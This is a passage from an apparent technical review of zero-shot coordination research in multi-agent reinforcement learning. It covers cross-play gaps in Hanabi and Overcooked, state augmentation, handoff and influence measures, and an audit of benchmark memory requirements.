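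Ideally, the strangers would come from different programmers who had each written the method from its description. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by creating 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details of the code. They kept the 11 that learned to play Yokai, another cooperative card game, reasonably well. Agents averaged 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions. Different seeds were therefore a fair substitute for different programs, at least for this method in this game.

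Other-Play has two main weaknesses. The designer has to know which labels are interchangeable, and some private codes survive the relabelling. One Hanabi agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works even when the colours are shuffled. Another agent could just as well use it to mean "play your fourth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can leave agents with several equally good but incompatible solutions. They added a tie-breaking rule that solves the problem as they had formalised it. But they thought zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that their formal problem did not capture its aims.

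### What a small gap can mean

Agents can also avoid private codes without any relabelling. Policy gradient methods commonly add an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with IPPO, an ordinary method in which each agent learns separately. With a bonus of 0.01, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, while four-player teams scored 24.59 and 0.31. A bonus of 0.05 raised the cross-play scores to 24.45 for two players and 24.10 for four, with little loss in self-play. The two-player result was better than that of any earlier method designed to improve cross-play. The 24-point gap in four-player teams therefore came more from one training setting than from a general inability of IPPO to produce compatible agents.

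Forkel and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. In an idealised version of training, a large enough entropy bonus leads every run to the same joint policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. Agents from different runs are compatible because they have learned to play the same way. A Hanabi agent still has to respond to its partner's hints, but it may play badly if its partner means something else by them. High cross-play scores show that the training runs agree with one another, but not that an agent can adjust to a partner with different habits.

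A small gap also doesn't show that agents have no conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured conventions in Hanabi without swapping partners. For each card played, they calculated the exact probability of a mistake from the hints the player had received and the cards in view. If mistakes are rarer than predicted, the player probably knows something that the hints did not literally convey. Agents trained to take hints literally made 1.57 percentage points fewer mistakes than predicted. The difference was as much as 21.68 points for agents trained to read more into hints, and 26.16 points for people on an online Hanabi platform.

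Those people belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they can rely heavily on it and still play with strangers from the same community. As Fukushima and Puphal acknowledge, the measure doesn't capture only conventions, because a partner who tends to give hints about playable cards also makes mistakes rarer. But unlike a drop in score, it can be used to locate a convention. The human players' largest advantage over the agents came from hints that pointed to a card other than the ones touched.

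### A gap with nothing to agree on

In Hanabi, cross-play scores fall because agents give the same hint different meanings. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Button Game to show that cross-play scores can also fall when agents' meanings don't conflict. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

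The game itself makes the bulb's number odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button Alice presses. With three buttons, it might work like this:

| Alice presses | Bulb for a dog | Bulb for a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Button 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Button 3 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose Alice always presses button 1 in training. Bob learns that bulb 1 means a dog and bulb 2 means a cat, and the pair gets a perfect score. Then Bob meets another Alice, who always presses button 3. He now sees bulb 5 or 6, which he has had little or no practice with. If he uses a Q-table, what he learned about bulbs 1 and 2 is stored in other rows, so it doesn't help him. If he guesses at random, the pair averages 0.

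Yet Bob doesn't need to know Alice's habits, because "odd means dog" is correct with every possible Alice. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs with Q-learning and found that they succeeded in self-play but failed with new partners. They then trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, so that he saw all the bulbs. He got a perfect score with all ten of the other Alices, which he had not trained with. He succeeded because he had learned to read all the bulbs, not because he had become better at coordinating.

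A gap between self-play and cross-play performance can therefore have several causes. Agents may have learned a poor policy, a good policy that fails in unfamiliar situations, or conventions that conflict. Gessler and colleagues regard only conflicting conventions as a true coordination problem.

### Were the Overcooked agents merely lost?

Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. In the research version, two agents move around a small grid, put onions in a pot, fetch a plate and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. Researchers have used it widely to test how well agents work with people. In most of its five standard kitchens, agents have trouble working with new partners.

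Gessler and colleagues noticed that ordinary situations could disrupt trained agents. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, either cook can do every step of making soup. But when a person left plates on several counters, agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could still have made soup. The researchers suspected that the agents had never practised in such situations.

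To test this, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with an extra step called state augmentation. At intervals during training, they paired the agents in every combination and saved every tenth state of the resulting games. Each agent then continued training in self-play, but started each game from one of the saved states. An agent might therefore start in a kitchen that two other agents had left in a mess. It never trained with those agents, so it could not develop a shared convention with them through practice.

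| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play / cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play / cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

In the three kitchens where ordinary agents had trouble, the augmented agents did much better with strangers, and none of their pairings failed completely. In Forced Coordination, the gap almost disappeared. A counter divides this kitchen, so the cooks have to pass things across it to make every soup. They can cooperate without any private agreement, as long as they know what to do with whatever appears on the counter.

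Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the gap came from poor coverage of possible states, and that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, but substantial gaps remained in the other two kitchens, partly because the augmented agents also did better in self-play. The gap fell from 55% of the self-play score to 26% in Coordination Ring, and from 64% to 24% in Counter Circuit.

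The remaining failures with new partners could come from unfamiliar states that the augmentation missed, since it collected only some of the states from a limited number of games. They could also come from conflicting habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, if one cook walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they will get in each other's way however well they know the kitchen. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It may also slightly overstate how well the augmented agents work with new partners, because all ten learned from the same collection of states and then played with one another. If some of those states favoured a particular way of working, the agents could have learned the same habits without ever training together. Pairing agents from two groups of ten, each trained on its own collection of states, would test this.

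Results from other researchers show how much the gap in the same kitchen can vary with training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also trained ordinary self-play agents with IPPO. Their agents had a gap of 66 in Cramped Room, compared with 2 for Gessler and colleagues' agents, and a gap of 190 in Forced Coordination, compared with 61.

Kang and colleagues' own method, State-Blocked Coordination, trains an agent with both copies of itself and unusual partners. These partners are trained to avoid certain states, such as a particular square, so that they take detours and find other ways to finish the job. In Coordination Ring, the agent scored 333 in self-play and 316 with strangers. In Counter Circuit, it scored 246 in self-play and 168 with strangers.

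The Counter Circuit result also shows why the gap is a poor way to rank methods. State-Blocked Coordination has a gap of 78 there. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to partner a collection of self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled versions, has a gap of only 4. But Fictitious Co-Play scores 107 with strangers, far less than State-Blocked Coordination's 168. An agent that stood still would have no gap, and another method has a gap of 5 in Forced Coordination because it does badly with everybody, scoring 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play.

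Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play with the agents. State-Blocked Coordination achieved the highest scores in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery, which is good evidence that its agents are robust partners. But given what state augmentation achieved, success in these kitchens may largely reflect practice with a wider range of situations.

Another of their tasks involves a clearer conflict of conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different destinations, which they can share out in 24 ways. Ordinary agents scored 990 in self-play and 77 with strangers, while agents trained with State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 and 957. The latter had trained with partners that chose different destinations, so they had probably learned to watch where the others were going and take what was left. The scores don't prove this, because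 agents from different runs could have learned the same allocation. One could check by sending a partner to a different destination to see whether the agent changes course.

### OvercookedV2: a recipe that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues redesigned Overcooked so that familiarity with the kitchen would no longer be enough. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only a limited area around them. The game has several ingredients and draws a recipe at random at the start and, optionally, again after each delivery. Other optional settings start the cooks in random places and deduct points for delivering the wrong dish. A sign shows the recipe, but in the main test kitchens only one cook can get near enough to read it. This creates meaningful partial observability, as in the lamp game, where only one agent can see the lamp.

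The kitchens come in three types, which differ in how the informed cook can tell a stranger what to make:

- In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook. Pressing it costs points.
- The Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens have no such button, but the cooks find out when a delivery is correct. They can use this feedback to work out what a signal means. If an onion on the counter is followed by a successful onion soup, for instance, the cooks can use the same signal next time.
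- In the Demo Cook kitchens, the cooks have neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook has to show what the recipe is by starting to make it.

A guessing game used by Forkel and colleagues shows why the button should matter. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by turning a light on or off, which loses no points. She can instead show him the animal, which loses 3 points. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Partners that have agreed on what the light means score 10, but strangers with opposite codes score −10. If both codes are equally common, using the light with a stranger scores 0 on average, while showing the animal scores 7. Bob cannot learn which code a new Alice uses by practicing with the light beforehand.

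(Language models have trouble with a version of this game too. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have secured by showing the animal.)

Gessler and colleagues trained agents in two kitchens of each type, using four methods. The table gives the average cross-play score, with the gap in brackets. Wrong deliveries and button presses can make scores negative.

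| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 (210) | −17 (176) | 4 (116) | 46 (22) |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 (175) | −16 (183) | −9 (131) | 6 (79) |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | −81 (220) | −55 (230) | −3 (131) | 6 (25) |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | −30 (220) | −12 (142) | −11 (193) | 23 (68) |
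| Demo Cook Simple | 36 (138) | 112 (54) | 47 (96) | 1 (25) |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 (140) | 60 (138) | 62 (104) | 13 (31) |

State augmentation did much less here than in the original kitchens. In Grounded Coordination Ring and Test-Time Protocol Simple, the gap grew slightly. In Test-Time Protocol Wide, it shrank from 220 to 142, but mainly because the augmented agents' self-play score fell from 194 to 137. Fictitious Co-Play had the smallest gap in every kitchen, but its self-play scores were also low (only 22 in Demo Cook Simple).

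Demo Cook Simple is the exception. State augmentation raised its cross-play score from 36 to 112, so much of the original gap seems to have come from unfamiliar situations. This makes sense because an ingredient in the pot is evidence of the recipe no matter which partner put it there, so the uninformed cook mainly has to recognise it, as Bob has to recognise the bulbs in the Button Game.

The self-play agents in OvercookedV2 do coordinate with their own partners. In Test-Time Protocol Wide, they averaged 194, which would be very hard if the uninformed cook were guessing the recipe. In recordings of the games, Gessler and colleagues saw agents signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A cook that acts on this signal is responding to what its partner knows. With an unfamiliar partner, the same agents often stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. This failure shows that their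 code was private, not that they lacked one or were replaying a script.

### Learning to read a stranger

Newer results suggest that the gap in Demo Cook Simple depends partly on how agents see the kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents there and got a cross-play score of 116.8, compared with 47 in the original study. They attribute the improvement to centring each agent's view on the agent itself, whereas Gessler and colleagues had placed what each agent could see on a map of the whole kitchen. With the whole map, agents had developed conventions tied to particular places, and shuffling the ingredients did not prevent this.

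The paper's own method, MATE, adds a form of joint attention. People often agree on what to do by looking at the same thing. In MATE, each agent receives a map of what its partner's neural network was paying attention to a moment earlier. Training also rewards agents for attending to relevant objects and to whatever the partner is about to attend to. In Demo Cook Simple, MATE scored 143.3 in self-play and 132.2 with strangers. The high-entropy method reached 125.3 with strangers at its best setting, so MATE's advantage over simpler methods was modest. One likely reason is that the cooks' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of the 400 time steps, and agents could share attention only where their views overlapped.

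The advantage was much larger in the Card Alignment Game, in which two players must pick the same one of five cards after seven rounds of deliberation. Ordinary agents always succeeded in self-play but did no better than chance with strangers. Other-Play agents were at chance with everybody, because the method forbids a fixed favourite card without providing another way to agree. MATE agents picked the same card 87% of the time in self-play and 82% with strangers. But the comparison is a little unfair. As Benintendi and colleagues describe the game, players observe only the cards and the current stage, so the attention map gave MATE agents a means of communication that the Other-Play agents lacked. When the researchers removed the map, MATE did no better than Other-Play. The experiment shows that agents can learn to use such a channel with strangers, but they could not use it with a partner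 that does not share its attention.

ConventionPlay, a method from Sriraman and colleagues, starts from the idea that an unfamiliar partner may be able to change its habits. It uses the cross-play matrix to sort agents into groups whose members work well together, and treats each group as following one convention. It then trains partners that can follow some of these conventions but not others. The main agent learns to work with both these flexible partners and rigid ones that know a single convention. To do well, it has to find out what its partner can do and lead that partner to the best convention they share.

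The researchers tested this in three tasks: a repeated matching game, a task in which agents meet at a landmark, and a simulated production task called Task-Relay. In the matching game, where conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 53% of the maximum with flexible partners, compared with 24% for Fictitious Co-Play. With rigid partners, it scored 37%, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play. When a rigid partner stuck to the worst convention, most other methods adopted it after one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six. Trying alternatives usually lowers the score only slightly, but in one version of Task-Relay ConventionPlay scored 7 percentage points below the best method with rigid partners.

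The length of this testing phase is better evidence of responding to a partner than a cross-play score, because it shows the agent changing its behaviour according to what the partner does. But Sriraman and colleagues have not tried ConventionPlay in any version of Overcooked, Kang and colleagues tested state blocking only in the original kitchens, and Benintendi and colleagues used only Demo Cook Simple. The kitchens where strangers must work out a code as they go most clearly require an agent to learn from its partner, and none of these methods has been tested in them yet.

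## Can a team score well when its members do not rely on each other?

A team can score well, even with unfamiliar partners, if one member does all the work. In most Overcooked kitchens, one cook can make all the soup while the other stands still. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how often one cook's work made the other's possible, and compared the counts with the scores.

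### Tasks that need more than one agent

The study builds on an older distinction from automated planning. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) call a problem k-agent solvable if some k members of the team could solve it alone. A problem has required cooperation if the team can solve it but no single member can. Often this is because the agents have different abilities. For example, a parcel going to a remote address in another city may need both a truck and a plane. Identical agents can also need each other. If two parcels must go to different towns along one-way roads, a single truck that delivers the first can't come back to deliver the second.

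Checking whether a problem requires cooperation is hard in general, although in a small kitchen one can usually tell by looking. To prove that the general check is hard, Zhang and Kambhampati take any planning problem for one agent and add a helper that can reach the goal in one step, once the first agent has done something easy. The enlarged problem always has a solution, and it requires cooperation exactly when the first agent cannot solve the original problem alone. So the check is at least as hard as single-agent planning, for which no known fast method works on every problem.

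Forced Coordination requires cooperation because one cook has the onions and plates and the other has the pots. In Counter Circuit, a corridor runs around a long counter, and a cook can either carry onions around it or pass them across. *Melting Pot 2.0*, a 2022 collection of multi-agent tests, includes a version of this kitchen and describes passing as optional but much more efficient. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), a perfect score requires passing. Whether cooperation is required can therefore depend on the goal, since one cook working alone in Counter Circuit can make a soup but cannot make as many as possible.

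Even required cooperation doesn't mean that the agents have to respond to each other. Zhang and Kambhampati define a plan as a fixed list of actions, each assigned to an agent, so a plan is a script for the whole team.

### Following one onion over the counter

Biswas and colleagues describe the game in STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Suppose that Alice passes an onion to Bob in Counter Circuit:

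| Time step | Action | Relevant precondition | Relevant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alice puts the onion on the counter | Alice is holding the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| 14 | Bob picks it up | The onion is on the counter | Bob is holding the onion |
| 19 | Bob puts it in the pot | Bob is holding the onion | The onion is in the pot |

An interdependence is a pair of actions by different agents in which the first supplies what the second needs. If agent j acts at time t and agent i acts k steps later, the formal condition is

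add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k), with i ≠ j

where "add" is the set of facts that an action makes true and "pre" is the set of its preconditions. Steps 10 and 14 form such a pair, with Alice as the giver and Bob as the receiver. Steps 14 and 19 don't, because Bob takes both actions.

The interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must end up as part of the goal, so the onion has to go into a soup that counts. Second, the exchange must not loop, meaning that Alice must not get the onion back later in the same state, and Bob must not have held it in that state before. The exchange is non-constructive if Bob puts the onion back on the counter and Alice picks it up again, or if Bob leaves it on another counter until time runs out.

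The count depends on how the researcher describes the actions. In the paper's example, the only listed effect of Alice putting down an onion is the onion's new position. Putting it down also frees her hands. If the researcher also listed this effect, the formal condition would fail, because Bob can pick up the onion whether or not Alice's hands are free.

### Equal scores, unequal reliance

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with four methods. Each method creates a varied population of partners, then trains one agent to work with them. One is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), described earlier. Of the others, MEP rewards variety among the partners, HSP adds partners with biases like those people might have, and COLE concentrates on partners that are hard to work with. Each agent played with a copy of itself, with a model trained to imitate people, and with human participants. In Counter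 Circuit, it also played with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the middle counter for it to collect.

The tables list the average reward, then the average number of constructive interdependences. The last column is the share of people's offers that the agent did not take up.

| Counter Circuit | Scripted cook | Itself | Human model | People | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 / 0.60 | 120 / 10.23 | 100 / 7.52 | 76 / 1.89 | 70% |
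| MEP | 43 / 0.83 | 100 / 1.05 | 140 / 1.05 | 50 / 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | 0 / 0 | 120 / 1.82 | 160 / 4.50 | 41 / 1.38 | 81% |
| FCP | 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 100 / 6.02 | 23 / 0.97 | 98% |

| Forced Coordination | Itself | Human model | People | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 200 / 30.43 | 200 / 35.00 | 57 / 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 140 / 29.50 | 180 / 29.50 | 44 / 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 100 / 22.87 | 180 / 30.00 | 61 / 12.05 | 41% |
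| FCP | 80 / 16.00 | 120 / 24.00 | 35 / 7.06 | 37% |

The clearest contrast is between COLE and HSP in Counter Circuit. Both scored 120 in self-play, but the COLE team had 10.23 constructive interdependences, or useful handoffs, and the HSP team only 1.82. This version of Overcooked, introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), awards 20 points for each soup of three onions. At that rate, both teams made six soups, and COLE averaged about 1.7 useful handoffs per soup while HSP averaged 0.3. This fits an observation in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) that many different joint plans in Overcooked earn similar rewards.

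In games with people, reward and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable sign of cooperation only where the task requires it. The low correlation does show that reward is a poor guide to handoffs in Counter Circuit, but the high one is less informative because it follows almost automatically from the layout. In Forced Coordination, three onions and a plate must cross the counter for every soup, so there should be four handoffs per soup, or the reward divided by five. For COLE with people, 56.87 ÷ 5 = 11.37, exactly the reported count, and the counts for the other three agents are within 0.15 of this prediction. A strong correlation here is a check on the counting and would appear even if the cooks were following scripts.

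Some of the other figures are harder to explain. COLE earned 200 points when paired with itself in Forced Coordination, which should have taken 40 handoffs, but the table lists 30.43. MEP has identical counts with itself and with the human model in both kitchens, even though its scores differ. The identical counts may be a copying error. For MEP with the scripted cook, the table lists 0.83 constructive interdependences and the text lists 1.83. Both are well below the 6.59 that the paper gives for two cooks following the passing strategy, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. But the 6.59 is an upper limit that should be the same whichever agent is tested, and the paper gives 4.425 for COLE and 0 for HSP and FCP.

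The number of participants is also unclear. The paper mentions 36 people, but five of them took part in a pilot, leaving 31 in the final study. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) also released a longer version, which includes a paired test with 23 degrees of freedom. That implies 24 pairs of measurements, so some results may come from fewer than 31 people.

### Did the agents ignore offers of help?

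With the scripted cook, COLE left 89% of offers unused, MEP left 76%, and HSP and FCP left all of them. Ignoring the partner cannot fully explain why HSP and FCP delivered no soup, because one cook can make soup alone in Counter Circuit. The scripted cook may have got in the way, or the onions piling up on the counter may have disrupted the agents. Gessler and colleagues had seen trained agents get stuck when a person left plates lying around.

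The figures for people also need a baseline. In the longer version, Biswas and colleagues count any usable placement as an offer, even when a person puts down an onion just to free their hands. In Forced Coordination, agents left 37–41% of offers unused even though they could not make soup without the other cook. Some of these items were presumably surplus or came too late. In Counter Circuit, the same agents left 70–98% unused, an increase of 32 to 62 percentage points. This increase is better evidence that the agents missed chances to cooperate than the raw rates are.

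Participants didn't necessarily notice, and rated their partners' responsiveness at an average of 3.33 out of 5. Questionnaires are useful, but people may value predictability in a teammate as much as responsiveness. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops rating scales for artificial teammates, predicts higher ratings for a rule-based partner than for one trained by reinforcement learning, partly because people can form more stable expectations about it. A memorized script would have the same advantage.

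### Does a handoff show a response?

Constructive interdependence shows that one agent used what another did, but not that the agents responded to each other. In the example above, Alice could be following a script that tells her to put an onion on the counter at step 10, and Bob could be following one that tells him to reach for it at step 14. Their handoff would meet every condition in the definition, even though neither cook was responding to the other.

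Agents can also respond to each other without handoffs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the paper that introduced HSP, describes Coordination Ring as a kitchen where the players must avoid blocking each other. If a cook coordinates by stepping aside, or by going to the other pot because its partner is busy at the first one, the measure would miss it because no object is passed.

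A low count isn't necessarily a fault either. HSP paired with the human model had the highest score in Counter Circuit, 160, with 4.5 constructive interdependences. COLE paired with itself had more than twice as many but scored 120. Passing onions saves walking, but it can waste time if the receiver isn't ready. Working separately may be sensible, particularly when the two cooks don't know each other. The measure also doesn't account for what would have happened without the handoff, so it counts Alice's help even if Bob could have fetched his own onion just as quickly.

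*Beyond Task Performance*, a 2026 study of foraging agents, measures how much of the completed work depended on teams with complementary roles. It also measures the delay between two teams' peaks in activity, which may reflect poor coordination or simply that one team's job comes before the other's.

Another approach is to test whether an agent can predict its partner's actions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), an Overcooked agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, and the researchers use the partner's predicted position to infer what the agent expects the partner to do. Accurate predictions suggest that the agent has learned something about its partner, but it may not use this knowledge when choosing its own actions.

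A better test is to change the partner. *Melting Pot 2.0* has one scenario in which the other cook is skilled at a joint strategy and another in which the other cook never moves. An agent has adapted to its partner if it takes the skilled cook's onions but does everything itself when its partner stands still. An agent that works alone in both scenarios may make many soups without adapting to either partner.

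*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Overcooked in which the cooks must both cooperate and agree. They can make any of three salads, all of which need one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, and they have to settle on one without talking.

NestRL trains agents in stages. It first trains a group of agents to adapt to hand-designed partners that don't adapt. The final agent then learns to work with this group, whose members adjust to what it does. In a study with 25 people, the final agents succeeded more often than the alternatives, and participants found them more responsive. The agents also adapted over the course of a round. This is more relevant evidence of responding to a partner than their success rate, because an agent could succeed by choosing the same salad until the person gave in.

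### Rewarding agents for helping each other

If agents rarely discover handoffs by themselves, training could reward them directly. Biswas and colleagues tried this with FCP, MEP and HSP, using

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive interdependence

Over five million training steps, the agents learned to produce more constructive interdependences, while agents trained on task reward alone hardly improved in this respect. Both groups earned about the same task reward, so the extra handoffs did not help the agents make more soup. The trial followed agents only during training and did not test whether they would accept more offers from people.

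A cruder bonus can lower the score. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) rewarded agents whenever one dropped an item and another soon picked it up. In Pipeline, a kitchen where three cooks have to move onions along a chain, the average score fell from 105.1 to 48.0. In some training runs the agents largely ignored the bonus, and in others they passed items back and forth to collect it. Biswas and colleagues' rules against loops and unused objects exclude such exchanges, which may be why their bonus did not reduce the score. However, the two trials used different kitchens and team sizes, so they are not directly comparable.

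Sheng and Paleja's alternative is to reward influence. At each step, they identify the action that they expect to change the positions and possession of objects and agents the most. One predictor estimates the probability ω that a teammate will take this action within the next four steps, given what the team currently observes. A second estimate, q, also takes into account what the first agent has just done. The first agent's reward is

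influence = the average, over all teammates, of max(q − ω, 0)

For example, if putting down an onion raises the predicted probability of a follow-up from 30% to 55%, the influence on that teammate is 0.25. If it lowers the probability, the influence is zero. The four-step window gives teammates time to walk over. In three-cook Pipeline, a seven-step window gave scores 32% lower than a four-step window, perhaps because more of the follow-ups within seven steps would have happened anyway.

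With this reward, MAPPO's score in three-cook Pipeline rose from 105.1 to 155.5. It rose less in three-cook Asymmetric Advantages, from 176.7 to 195.6. Influence may be unnecessary in kitchens that are easier to learn. Ordinary self-play agents scored 504.3 in three-cook Cramped Room, compared with 432.0 for MAPPO with the influence reward.

The complete method also trains an agent to steer its team towards patterns of play that have earned high scores. Thirty people tested it, ten alone with an agent and twenty in pairs. With one person in Pipeline, the new agent's teams averaged 251.4, against 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with another method, GAMMA. With two people in Forced Coordination, they averaged 479.1, against 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA. The paper reports significant advantages over both methods in these two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. These scores suggest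 the agent is a better partner, but they don't measure how much it influenced people or responded to them.

Influence comes closer than a count of handoffs to measuring whether a teammate responds, because it compares predictions of the teammate's action made with and without knowing what the first agent did. But one agent's action can help predict another's without causing it, so scripted agents can score on influence too. Suppose Alice and Bob follow scripts and the kitchen looks the same at several points in the game. When Alice puts down an onion, her action reveals which point the scripts have reached, and therefore what Bob will do next. The predicted probability of Bob's next action rises and Alice earns an influence reward, even though Bob would have done the same if she had kept the onion.

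## Which popular benchmarks require memory or information from teammates?

A blind training run or a change of partner tests one task at a time. Statistics on trained agents, such as Sheng and Paleja's measure of influence, can cover dozens of tasks at once but are harder to interpret. Tessera and colleagues used blind agents in 2025 and a statistical audit of 37 scenarios in 2026.

### Predicting partners without seeing them

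The prediction task described earlier, from the 2025 paper by Tessera and colleagues, is called the Prediction Game. Its four agents are rewarded for predicting one another's actions, and they see at most their two neighbours' previous moves. The average scores were:

| | Sighted, with memory | Sighted, no memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the partners they trained with | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
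| With two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents without memory received no observations, no time step and no record of their own actions. A network without memory that always gets the same input must choose the same action every time, or choose at random with the same probabilities, so these agents could not have replayed a script like LRLR. They presumably scored 9.23 because each mostly repeated one action. The agents with memory used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state can change even when the input doesn't, so a blind recurrent agent can count the steps and follow a script.

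The replacement partners were programs that held each action for a fixed number of steps before moving to the next. With four actions and three steps each, a program might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and start again. The starting action varied randomly between episodes. The paper gives a rule for the programs' actions but not for their predictions. If they earned nothing for predictions, part of the drop would have happened however well the other two agents played. But sight clearly helped little, because the sighted agents scored about the same as the blind ones.

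Tessera and colleagues trained some agents alongside such programs from the start, and these agents needed both sight and memory to predict the programs well. If an agent has just seen its partner play 1 but can't remember earlier moves, it can't tell whether this was the first 1 or the third. Its best guess is another 1, which is right two times out of three. An agent with memory can count the 1s and predict when its partner will change.

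Blind agents also made some progress in Multi-Agent Brax (MABrax), where each agent controls part of a simulated robot and the team has to make the robot move forward. An agent normally senses the joint angles and speeds of its own part and of the parts next to it. When Tessera and colleagues removed all of this information, agents still earned non-trivial rewards with several of the robots. These agents received no input, whereas Ellis and colleagues' blind StarCraft agents still received the time step and a list of available actions.

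This result is still weaker than the one for StarCraft maps such as 3s5z, where blind agents won as often as sighted ones. Earning some reward without sensors shows only that agents can do part of the task without them. Sighted agents did better without memory than with it. The researchers' explanation is that a robot's current joint angles and speeds are enough to determine the best forces to apply.

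### How the 37-scenario audit works

For the 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues trained agents with IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, and ran every combination ten times. They then applied six diagnostics to the trained agents:

| Diagnostic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Memory gap | How much higher agents with memory score than agents without it |
| Observation–action relevance | How much an agent's current observation helps to predict its action |
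| History–action relevance | How much an agent's past helps to predict its action, given its current observation |
| Private information flow | How much one agent's past and current observation help to predict another's action, given the other's own past and observation |
| Action coupling | How much two agents' simultaneous actions help to predict each other, given both observations |
| Directed information | How much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, given the other's own past |

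All but the memory gap use mutual information, which is a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a quantity x is its entropy, H(x). If an agent is equally likely to play L or R, the entropy of its move is 1 bit, and if it always plays L, the entropy is 0. Write H(x | y) for the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. The mutual information is then

I(x ; y) = H(x) − H(x | y)

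In the expression I(x ; y | z), someone already knows z, and only what y adds to it counts.

Now let hᵢ be everything agent i saw and did up to the previous step, oᵢ its current observation and aᵢ its action. J is the average score, as before. The four diagnostics that the audit relies on most are:

memory gap = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

private information flow from i to j = I(hᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ)

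action coupling = I(aᵢ ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ)

directed information from i to j = the average, over all time steps, of I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

The researchers divide each information measure by the uncertainty about aⱼ before that information is known, so the result ranges from 0 to 1. Because full histories are too large to handle, they substitute the network's internal state for agents with memory and a window of recent steps for agents without it.

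With limited data, estimates of how related two quantities are tend to be above zero even when the quantities are unrelated. To allow for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions separately within each episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a value as meaningful if it was higher than the average for the shuffled data. For memory, they required both meaningful history–action relevance and a statistically significant gap in scores.

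A scenario passed a test if any agent in any of the training set-ups passed it. The researchers call this rule conservative, and it does reduce the risk of missing a property that is present, but it also raises the risk of reporting one that is absent. If the real and shuffled values differed only by chance, the real value would be above average about half the time, and at least one of four independent set-ups would pass 15 times out of 16. Many scenarios did fail, so the actual error rate must be lower, but the passes are still less trustworthy than the failures.

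### Where memory helped

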